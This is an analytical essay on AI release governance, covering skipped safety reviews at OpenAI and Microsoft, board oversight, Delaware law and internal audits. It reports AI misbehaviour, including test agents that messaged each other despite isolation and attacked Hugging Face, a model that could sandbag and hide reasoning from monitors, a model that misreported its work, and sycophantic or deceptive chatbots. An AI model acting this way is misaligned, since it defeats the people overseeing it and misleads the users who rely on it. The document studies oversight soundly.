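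The test had come to light two years earlier, when the New York Times article *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance* (Roose, 2024) reported the account of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Kokotajlo also said the joint board did nothing to stop a wider rollout after it learned of the test. A Microsoft spokesman at first denied that the company had used any OpenAI model in India. After the article appeared, Microsoft confirmed it had used an early version of GPT-4 in small tests without the joint board's prior review. This admission supports the sworn testimony that the companies skipped the review.

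Altman's part in the test is less certain. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, says only that he failed to tell OpenAI's directors about it. thezvi's *OpenAI #12* also draws on Hagey's reporting, but says that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to launch the test. If Altman heard of the test only afterwards and kept quiet, he misled his directors but didn't approve a breach.

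Campbell was worried about the precedent, though she did not think the model posed a huge risk. She said the company needed safety processes "we know are being followed reliably". If a partner skips the review of a weak model and nothing happens, its engineers may expect to do the same with a stronger one. Also, no one can be sure a model is low-risk until someone has examined it.

thezvi thinks the harm may have been larger. Bing's chatbot, known as Sydney, became notorious in early 2023 for threatening some users and declaring love to others. Conversations with it spread across the web, and developers train later models on text from the web, so thezvi argues that the deployment plausibly had permanent effects on all future AIs. This is speculative, and most of the famous conversations date from the public launch in February 2023 rather than the test in India. But a review before the test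 might have found the behaviour before that launch.

Microsoft's small test had some merit. Trying a model on a limited group is a form of staged access, and a company that needs full approval for every experiment will learn more slowly. A quick approval procedure for small tests would have avoided this delay without leaving Microsoft to decide alone.

### Three features and one approval

According to the summary of Hagey's reporting, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

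This account has been reported but not proven. Altman might have lied, or he might have confused features awaiting approval with approved ones. The joint board's records would probably settle the matter, but OpenAI does not appear to have published them. Nobody has publicly linked any harm to the two unapproved features.

Even an honest mistake would have weakened the directors' oversight, because a director who believes reviewers have approved a feature has little reason to ask about it. In a public statement not made under oath, Toner said that Altman gave the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes "on multiple occasions". Marcus quotes her in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* as saying that this made it "basically impossible" to know how well those processes were working.

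Another former director, Tasha McCauley, gave similar evidence in a sworn deposition. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, according to Piedmont Exedra's report from the trial. Her remark supports Toner's general complaint but doesn't confirm the story of the three features. Both women voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, so they have an interest in defending that decision.

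### What Altman told Murati

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the joint board. In her video deposition, played in court on 6 May 2026, a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, and she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). She said she had the model reviewed anyway.

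The model appears to have been GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended in court that Altman had released it without a safety review and had falsely said that it needed none. If Murati is right, Altman did make that false statement, but the model had a safety review before its release.

Molo put his version of events to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and Musk's paid expert witness on nonprofit governance. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But Molo had asked him to assume that this version was true, so his answer is not evidence that OpenAI released the model without review.

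Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, had made the same accusation in a 52-page memo to the independent directors in 2023. One section was headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", referring to Jason Kwon, a senior executive, and the joint board. In sworn testimony on 1 October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*), Sutskever said that every screenshot in the section came from Murati and that he had never spoken to Kwon about it. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the joint board. He said he had once thought he knew whether Altman opposed the review, but "in hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it", and that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

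The accusation has fewer independent witnesses than it seems to, because Sutskever was repeating Murati, and thezvi thinks she was probably also a source for Hagey's article. According to thezvi, Hagey reported that the company's head lawyer denied saying what Altman attributed to him. That denial is the best support from anyone other than Murati.

Murati is still a fairly credible witness because she was under oath and had wanted Altman to stay. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), she pressed the directors for a fuller justification when they dismissed him. But she now runs a rival AI company. There could also have been a misunderstanding; if a lawyer said that the model probably didn't need a full review, Altman might have taken that as clearance. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reported that Altman,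 on the stand, answered attacks on his credibility by saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson", which doesn't explain what he told Murati.

Thezvi, a harsh critic of Altman, still thinks it was "not crazy" not to send GPT-4 Turbo to the joint board. GPT-4 Turbo was a variant of a model already on the market, and reviewers have limited time. A company could reasonably let a lawyer or safety lead waive the review of a minor variant. But if Murati is right, nobody with the authority to waive this review had done so, which is worse than a waiver.

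The jury's verdict for OpenAI did not resolve any of this, including whether Altman misled Murati. Musk had sued over OpenAI's conversion from a nonprofit into a for-profit company, and on 18 May the jurors decided unanimously, after less than two hours, that he had filed too late. Musk called this a "technicality" and said he would appeal, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73*. OpenAI's lawyers also got Campbell to say that in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company xAI. This may be relevant to Musk's motives, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI skipped its own review.

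### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to an existing model can also go wrong. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Over the next few days, users posted examples of it praising almost anything they wrote, from poor business ideas to a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

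OpenAI had reviewed the update. It described the process in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Before updates of this kind, staff ran automated tests of quality and safety, and experienced testers spent time talking to the model. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The automated results looked good, and the users seemed to like the model.

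Some of the expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The company had to weigh a few people's impressions against several sets of favourable numbers. It decided to launch, and later said this was "the wrong call". It has not said who made the decision.

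The A/B test results were less reassuring than they looked. In training the update, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. People often give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. An A/B test also measures what users like, so it could favor a flattering model just as the training had. The ratings couldn't show whether the model was behaving as it should, which was the testers' concern.

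OpenAI acknowledged that a model like this could raise concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. There is no reliable count of the people the update harmed in its few days of general use. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a rare effect could have reached many of them. The Preparedness Framework would have helped little, because it covers only much more severe harms.

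OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and let some users try updates early and comment on them. The decision in September 2026 to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra fits the first promise, but the researchers had test results to support it, which made it an easier case than one based on a vague sense that something was off.

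### Meta's chatbot standards

At Meta, the reviewers approved a bad standard. Horwitz (2025), in the Reuters article *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, offer false medical info*, described a 200-plus-page internal document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Staff and contractors used it to decide which chatbot answers were acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products. It allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. It also allowed a chatbot to help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

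Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, along with its chief ethicist, had approved chatbot rules that allowed flirting with a 14-year-old. After that, ordinary checking could not catch the problem, because a contractor who saw such an answer could correctly mark it as acceptable under the rules.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and acknowledged that the company had enforced its rules inconsistently. But the document was the working policy for the people training the chatbots. Reuters also asked about other passages, and reported that Meta had not changed some of them.

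Meta has not explained how so many people approved those passages. Each department may have looked mainly at its own part of the problem. A lawyer might ask whether an answer is illegal, while an engineer might ask whether two contractors would classify it the same way. The line at age 13 is reasonably easy to apply consistently, but it is still indefensible. A long list of approvals can also make each person less careful, because each assumes someone else has considered whether the rule is right.

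The amount of harm is unknown because Reuters did not establish how many children had such conversations. On the same day, it published an article about Thongbue Wongbandue, a cognitively impaired 76-year-old man who died after a fall on his way to meet a Meta chatbot. The chatbot had told him it was a real woman and had given him an address. Reuters found that the standards did not forbid chatbots from claiming to be real or proposing a meeting. The reviewers had not addressed this foreseeable danger, though a better rule might not have saved him.

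Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation the day after the report. Later that month, Meta said it would train its chatbots to avoid potentially inappropriate romantic conversations with teenagers.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

More review alone would not have prevented all of these failures. A technical lock on unapproved models could have stopped the test in India, but not Meta's chatbots, because they met an approved standard. An extra ethicist at OpenAI would not have stopped the India test, because Microsoft never submitted it for review.

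| Type of failure | Case | Remedy that fits | Would a longer timetable have fixed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | The GPT-4 test in India | A technical lock that keeps a model from outside users, including a partner's, until reviewers record their approval | No, because nobody had submitted the model for review |
| False report of review | The three GPT-4 features; the legal clearance that Murati disputed | Written approvals and waivers that go straight from the people who grant them to the people who rely on them | No, unless someone had used the time to check |
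| Evidence ignored | The GPT-4o update | A right for testers to hold a launch until someone has investigated their concern | Only if OpenAI had spent the time on the testers' concern |
| Wrong standard approved | Meta's chatbot rules | Independent readers, including child-safety specialists, and one person who answers for the whole document | Probably not, if the same departments had asked the same questions |

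OpenAI considered the testers' unease about the GPT-4o update before deciding against them, so "ignored" is a slightly harsh word. Either way, the remedy is to let testers delay a release while colleagues read the model's conversations. With two days to read a few hundred conversations from the A/B test, they might well have noticed how often the model praised weak ideas, as the public did over a single weekend. Another month of comparing users' reactions would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the same favourable result.

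The drawback of this remedy is that experienced testers often feel that something is wrong, and they are sometimes mistaken. If any of them could stop a launch indefinitely, a company would soon look for ways around them. It would be easier to accept a short hold that requires the tester to say what would resolve the concern.

A written waiver is much easier to put in place than a lock on deployment. If OpenAI had required one for GPT-4 Turbo, Altman's assurance would not have been enough, and Murati could have asked for the document. A written waiver would also protect a chief executive who had honestly misunderstood his lawyer. A lock is harder to arrange when two companies share a model, since Microsoft would have had to let OpenAI or a joint committee control what ran on Microsoft's servers.

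More time might have been enough to close the surveillance gap in OpenAI's Pentagon agreement. But in the cases in this section, someone had to start the review, check a claim, follow up on a concern or question the rule before more time could have helped.

### Why the known cases are a biased sample

These cases became public in unusual ways. The disputes about the joint board came out through a former OpenAI researcher, a fight over the company's chief executive and a lawsuit by one of its founders. Reporters obtained Meta's document. OpenAI published a frank account of the GPT-4o update, but only after users had posted many examples on social media.

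Successful reviews rarely become public. If a tester finds a dangerous fault and an engineer repairs it in time for the planned launch, the company has no particular reason to mention it. It may even prefer to keep quiet, since customers would learn that the model had recently been dangerous. For example, if Murati's account of the GPT-4 Turbo review is right, the safeguard worked and the model went through review, but outsiders learned the details only because the people involved fell out.

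Failures can also stay hidden, especially on classified networks or when the harm is spread thinly over many users. The known cases can therefore show how a review fails, but not how often reviews fail or whether OpenAI is worse than its competitors. Musk's lawsuit made OpenAI's former executives and directors answer questions about safety review under oath, and there appears to be no comparable public testimony from Google or Anthropic. More may emerge about OpenAI, because a judge in separate copyright suits has ordered it to hand over testimony from the Musk case, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026) reported.

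Companies could correct some of this bias by publishing how many proposals their reviewers approved unchanged, narrowed, delayed or stopped. Microsoft already publishes a count of its Sensitive Uses cases and could add their outcomes.

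## What boards can see and stop

When executives skip a review or misreport its result, the board of directors is usually the only body inside the company that can overrule them. Directors can set limits in advance, for example by requiring their own approval before anyone signs a contract for classified work. They can demand reports on tests and incidents, and approve or delay a particular release. They can also replace a chief executive they no longer trust.

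These powers are hard to use if directors hear of a launch the evening before, have nobody to check management's summary of the tests, or expect half the engineers to resign in protest. The best evidence on how well directors can use them comes from OpenAI. Two state attorneys general put its directors' powers in writing in 2025, and past and present directors had to testify at a trial in 2026 about how they had used theirs.

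### From advice to approval at OpenAI

OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024. At first the committee could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Its members were four directors (Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman) and five senior employees, including the chief scientist and the heads of Preparedness and safety systems. Its first task was to evaluate OpenAI's safety processes over 90 days, so the people who ran those processes were helping to evaluate them, as was Altman, who made the launch decisions as chief executive.

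The board changed this in September 2024. Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, the retired general. OpenAI promised that its leaders would brief the committee on the safety tests for every major release and report on monitoring afterwards. The committee would also approve the company's framework for launch decisions. But it had the power to delay a release "along with the full board", and Altman was still a director. It was unclear what would happen if the committee wanted a delay and the rest of the board did not.

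The answer became clearer when OpenAI reorganised its business. It wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with shareholders and a stated public purpose, under the control of the original nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have objected, and they used this position to obtain commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, contains the ones that matter most for deployment:

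- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract with the company gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release.
- When the company's directors or the committee's members deal with safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission and may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
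- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend all meetings of its board and board committees.

The second commitment goes further than the Preparedness Framework. The chief executive may overrule the Safety Advisory Group, but Kolter's committee can stop him, even if the model passed every test.

The agreement is less clear about which decisions count as "safety and security". Releasing a new model clearly counts. Contracting to supply an approved model to the Pentagon might count too, since the committee oversees practices in "model development and deployment". But OpenAI could treat that as an ordinary sale. The contract that would settle this went to the California attorney general and is not public. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of critics of the restructuring, has asked OpenAI to publish the wording and to disclose whether the committee reviewed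 the Pentagon deal.

The committee's right to information also has a gap. As chair, Kolter receives whatever the company's board regularly receives, plus anything else that board gets on safety. If management doesn't tell the company's directors about an incident, the agreement gives him no automatic right to hear of it, so he would have to know enough to ask.

### Two formal requests for delay

In November 2025, Kolter would not say whether the OpenAI safety committee he leads had ever halted a release or required changes to one, saying its proceedings were confidential (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). He also said the agreements with the attorneys general largely confirmed powers the committee already had.

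Six months later he had to answer under oath, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, he said "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more information or data before its final review, and that management had not pushed back.

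This is the best public evidence that a board committee has changed the date of an AI company's model release. The informal delays may matter more than the two formal ones, because a director can hold up a launch by asking for a missing test, without accusing anyone of recklessness or winning a vote.

Kolter did not say in his testimony how long the delays lasted or whether OpenAI changed the models as a result. The delays could have been anything from three days spent finding a missing table to two months spent building a new safeguard. Management may not have pushed back because it accepts the committee's authority, or because the committee has so far asked only for things that management could easily give. A delay that let a rival launch first would be a harder test of whether management accepts that authority.

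### What the committee could see in the summer of 2026

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during testing, before there was a release for the committee to halt. Employees had seen warning signs for weeks. Not For Private Gain compiled a timeline, mostly from OpenAI's disclosures. From 12 May, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages on an improvised message board. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later, and the attack followed that weekend.

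It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about these signs. Even if someone had, part-time directors could hardly have decided within three days whether to restart a test. They could have helped much earlier by requiring staff to stop a run when isolated agents make contact and to tell the committee's chair within a day. The discovery in May would then have been a matter for the board rather than for the engineers who happened to notice it.

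The committee's role in what followed is also unclear. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation into the attack. But when OpenAI described the August pause in training, it wrote only that "we" had slowed down, not whether the directors had asked for or approved this. The new monitoring alone used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. At most companies, a halt to major projects and a cost of that size would go to the board, so the directors probably knew, but they may not have influenced the decision.

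OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and any director would have found the evidence on it hard to judge. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra respected limits on its authority better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reported that Astra had more control over its chain of thought (the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read) and was less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected.

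A director who heard only about the better behaviour would have had little reason to delay the launch, but one who also heard about the evasion would want to know whether the model was misbehaving less or hiding it more. OpenAI fairly pointed out that the evasion appeared largely in tests where staff had told the model to evade. But this explanation came from the launch team, and a director needs someone outside the team to judge whether it is good enough.

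It is also unclear whether the committee had a part in holding back GPT-6.1 Astra later that month. Saachi Jain said the model was held back both because it tended to exceed its authority and because it fell short in how it told users what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Kolter had testified in May, so neither of his two formal requests can have concerned this model or GPT-6 Astra.

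On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. He alleges that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous "without proper oversight", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The article reports claims of public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, but not breach of the 2025 agreement. The case could still reveal what the directors knew, because Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about such incidents.

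### Members, conflicts and staff

On 9 September 2026, Paul Christiano joined the committee and the board of the nonprofit, which is now called the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation also gave him a non-voting observer's seat on the company's board. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, then founded the Alignment Research Center. He now also advises the US government's centre for AI standards, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

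Christiano's views make him an unusual choice for a company about to sell shares to the public. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at about 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, but warned that these figures were rough and subjective. He also wrote that outsiders should judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that they can verify. With him and Kolter, the committee has two members who can understand a technical report without having it explained to them.

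Most of Kolter and Christiano's fellow directors at OpenAI's nonprofit also sit on the company's board. California required that, within a year, a second director besides Kolter serve only on the nonprofit's board, and Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a similar condition. Christiano was appointed about six weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the agreements, accepts that he satisfies the condition but points out that he and Kolter are two of eleven directors.

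The other nine owe duties to both organisations, and some have money at stake in OpenAI's business. The *OpenAI Report Card* reports that D'Angelo, one of the committee's original members, held shares in Cerebras, a chip company, when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that buy OpenAI's products. A director whose shares would gain from OpenAI's growth has a reason to find the case for a launch convincing. These ties don't prove that any director put money before safety, and people with no ties to the industry may understand it less.

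The committee's lack of staff may be a bigger problem than its members' interests. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help the committee oversee the company, although it has hired people to give away money. At the Musk trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, so he may not have meant to deny the nonprofit's oversight role.

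OpenAI's directors could get analysts for Kolter's committee without anyone's permission. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General, the company must provide the people and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board has the final word if the two disagree. If the committee has no analysts of its own, the nonprofit's board has either not asked for them or not insisted.

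### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors voted to dismiss Altman, saying publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Dismissing the chief executive is the strongest power a board has, and these directors lost it within five days. They had the legal right to dismiss him. OpenAI's nonprofit then fully controlled the company, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no vote on the board.

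The directors had been collecting complaints for some time. Helen Toner, one of the four, testified that the cause was a "pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight, rather than any single thing. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that the process began when Sutskever, a fellow director, confided his concerns to her. Sutskever's memo accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. The directors could also draw on their own experience, including the false report about approved GPT-4 features.

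OpenAI's directors had not prepared for the reaction to their dismissal of Sam Altman. Microsoft learned of it minutes before the public did, and soon offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Many believed in Altman, and many stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. The directors gave staff almost no explanation beyond their first statement, so even employees who shared the directors' worries about safety had little reason to support them.

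If everyone left, the board would control a company without researchers, and the same people would build the same models at Microsoft with no nonprofit overseeing them. Sutskever also signed the letter, and he testified that he changed sides to try to keep OpenAI from being destroyed. By the night of 21 November, the company had agreed to take Altman back. Of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal, Toner, Sutskever and Tasha McCauley left the board and D'Angelo stayed.

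The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a short summary of the findings in March 2024. The firm concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted on a short timetable, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

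This is compatible with much of what Toner has said. She and McCauley complained about Altman's reports to them, and have not claimed that a particular model was about to cause a disaster. A board that can't rely on its chief executive's reports can't oversee safety, even if every current product is harmless. The firm's finding on safety is therefore narrower than the concern the old directors raised. Its criticism of the process is harder to dismiss, and Sutskever said in his 2025 deposition that the process was rushed and the board inexperienced. The new directors who received the findings had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, which is a reason to want more than a summary.

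A slower board might have done better by commissioning the investigation before the dismissal, lining up a permanent successor and preparing an explanation that staff could check. But this would have taken weeks, and the directors feared that Altman would work against them if he found out. Even then, employees and investors could still have moved to a competitor, and the board could not have stopped them.

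The committee's narrower power to delay a release is much easier to use than the power the directors tried to use in 2023, to dismiss a popular chief executive. Nobody has to choose sides over a delay, and few people would resign because a launch slips by two weeks. But the committee's power works only while executives comply. If a chief executive released a model against the committee's orders, the nonprofit could remove him or the company's directors. With OpenAI valued at $852 billion by May 2026, however, people opposed to the removal would have far more to lose than in 2023.

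### Anthropic's trust, founders and conventional boards

Anthropic tried to solve the problem of control by giving part of it to people with no financial stake in the company. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, set up in 2023, holds a special class of stock that lets the trustees choose some of the company's directors, and eventually a majority. Christiano was one of the first trustees.

The trust influences deployments mainly by choosing directors, who oversee the executives making release decisions. Unlike Kolter's committee, the trustees can't stop a launch themselves. But directors chosen by outsiders could press for safety on every subject that reaches the board, including contracts, without having to argue over what counts as a safety decision.

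Anthropic's shareholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority agrees. The company calls this a failsafe because the trust is an experiment and could go wrong. But the trustees might also lose their powers in a crisis like the one OpenAI's directors faced, if they angered nearly all of the investors at once. Nobody has publicly tested the shareholders' power to change the trust. Anthropic's trustees have never removed a chief executive or, as far as is known, forced a change to a release.

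At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes through shares with extra voting rights, so the directors who could dismiss him serve only as long as he wants them. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent, though neither is its chief executive. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Directors at these companies can ask questions, and have a legal duty to, but they cannot win a serious dispute with the founders.

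Founder control has one advantage for safety, but only if the founder becomes convinced that a model is dangerous. He can then shelve it the same day, and impatient investors can't remove him for it.

Microsoft has a conventional board, which shareholders elect and which can replace the chief executive. The company earns most of its money from products that don't depend on the next model, so a delay would threaten it less than it would threaten OpenAI. But no rule requires its directors to disregard profit when they consider safety. Boards at several of these companies may soon become more alike, since the White House accord of September 2026 calls for a board committee.

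### Directors' legal duties

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware law requires directors to make some effort to find out what is happening in their company. The rule comes from the 1996 *Caremark* case, about a healthcare company whose employees had made illegal payments to doctors. The court wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings important information to them. Under later rulings, directors are liable if they make no real effort to create such a system, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings.

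For years, almost no such claim succeeded. Shareholders have to show bad faith, meaning that directors knew they were failing in their duty. Honest mistakes and poor judgement don't count, and company charters usually protect directors from paying damages for carelessness. The *Caremark* court called this possibly the hardest theory in corporate law to win on.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the first kind of claim more realistic. Blue Bell, which made only ice cream, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the shareholders' complaint, the board had no food-safety committee, set aside no regular time to discuss food safety, and didn't require management to report safety problems. Managers had received several positive listeria tests that never appeared in the board's minutes. Blue Bell replied that it followed food regulations and that managers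 discussed operations with the board. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed because neither point showed that the directors had tried to monitor the one risk that could destroy the company.

The Delaware Court of Chancery applied this reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two 737 MAX crashes had killed 346 people. The complaint alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no way to receive internal safety complaints, and that directors treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The court let these claims go forward too. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid, and the company agreed to appoint a director with aviation safety experience. Neither ruling found any director liable, because both decided only whether shareholders had alleged enough to continue.

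Safety is as central to a company that builds frontier models as it is to an ice-cream maker. A board that never discussed it would be taking a legal risk as well as a practical one. But OpenAI has a committee that meets, asks for data and sometimes delays releases, so a claim that its directors made no effort would probably fail. A claim that they ignored warnings would depend on which warnings reached them. If the responders' findings of 27 June never left the engineering teams, the directors could say that they were not warned.

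This gives directors an incentive to stay uninformed, since a board that hears more warnings has more to answer for. The law partly counters that incentive, because a board that arranges to hear nothing risks the first kind of claim. Since a 2023 ruling about McDonald's, Delaware's duty of oversight has also covered senior executives, who must pass serious warnings upwards. A safety executive who kept the June findings from the board might therefore face a claim too.

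Most successful claims also involve a breach of law, not just a business risk that turned out badly. Until recently, few laws applied specifically to frontier models. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a director who knew the company was breaking its own framework could be ignoring a breach of law.

The board of a Delaware public benefit corporation can delay a profitable model for the public's sake with little fear of a lawsuit, but it can also choose to release the model. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must ultimately serve its shareholders, whereas those of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Members of the public can't sue over how directors strike that balance, and shareholders generally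 can only if they hold at least 2% of the shares, or a smaller stake in a listed company.

OpenAI's agreement with California is stricter because it allows no balancing on safety and security. A director who argued for an early release because a rival was about to win a large customer would be relying on a reason the company's charter forbids. In practice, the director could argue instead that the mission requires OpenAI to stay ahead, and it would be hard to prove which reason had motivated the director.

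### Internal audit

Boards depend on management for most of what they know, and the executives who write the reports usually want the launch. Large companies in other industries partly address this problem with internal auditors who report to the board. The board also approves the auditors' budget and the hiring and firing of their head. In a 2023 paper, Schuett proposed that frontier AI developers adopt this arrangement. He argued that auditors could find weak risk-management practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and serve as a contact for whistleblowers.

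An audit of releases would check whether the company's process works as management describes it. Suppose management has told the board that reviewers assess every model before launch. The auditor might take the last ten releases, including minor variants and tests with partners, and ask for the signed approval of each. She would compare the approval dates with the launch dates, and the raw test results with the summaries that went to the board. If two approvals were missing and one summary left out a failed test, she would report this directly to the board, and management would have to respond in writing by a set date.

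This kind of audit could have caught several of the failures at OpenAI. In the summer of 2026, the company publicly stressed the importance of monitoring its models' reasoning, but it did not run the monitors on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. An auditor with permission to compare a list of all the runs with a list of the monitored ones could find a gap like that without understanding how a model might escape. She could also have checked the GPT-4 features against the joint board's records before the directors relied on Altman's word.

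An audit would help the board less with the substance of a decision. Auditors could confirm that experts had considered Astra's ability to evade its monitors, but they could not tell the board whether the remaining risk was acceptable. A company can also follow a good process and still approve a bad standard, as Meta did with its chatbot rules. And because audits take weeks or months, the board would learn more about recent launches than about an imminent one.

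Auditing has considerable drawbacks. People who understand both auditing and frontier models are rare, and an AI company may prefer to employ them on the safety team, where they could fix problems instead of reporting them. Auditors take up engineers' time with interviews and requests for documents. They also need access to sensitive results and systems, so more people could leak them. Auditors who are too friendly with management, or who don't understand what they are reviewing, may falsely reassure directors with a clean report.

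OpenAI would also have to decide where its auditors report. Its agreement with California requires an audit and risk committee on the company's board, and internal auditors would ordinarily answer to that committee. But the nonprofit's safety committee has the power to halt a release. An auditor who found a missing approval would need to report directly to Kolter, or her report might wait a month with directors who have no special responsibility for the launch. A team of three or four people could start by checking whether the reviews that OpenAI's directors hear about took place, since the directors have had the most trouble with that question.

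## What extra time buys and what it costs

OpenAI's safety committee has formally requested delays to two models, but Zico Kolter did not say in his testimony what the company did with the extra time. A delay reduces harm only if someone uses it to learn something that could change the decision, or to improve the system or the contract. In the invented defence case, the month of testing helped because it revealed the missing "not". Spending that month waiting for a director to be available would have delayed the faulty summaries without fixing them.

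How much a company can learn from another week depends on what it already knows. By the end of a review, it usually has a long list of passed tests and can easily overestimate what they show.

### What a clean test leaves possible

Suppose testers give a model 10,000 tasks that might tempt it to do something dangerous, and it never does. Let p be the chance of failure in any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance that all n of them pass is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set that chance at 5%:

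(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher, a test of this size would produce a failure at least 95% of the time.

For 10,000 clean trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. If people use the model 10 million times a day, that allows up to 3,000 failures a day. The real number might be zero, but testers can't distinguish the two from this test. They would need 30 million clean trials to lower the limit to one failure a day. How much 3,000 failures matter depends on what they are, since working advice for attackers is much more serious than clumsy answers.

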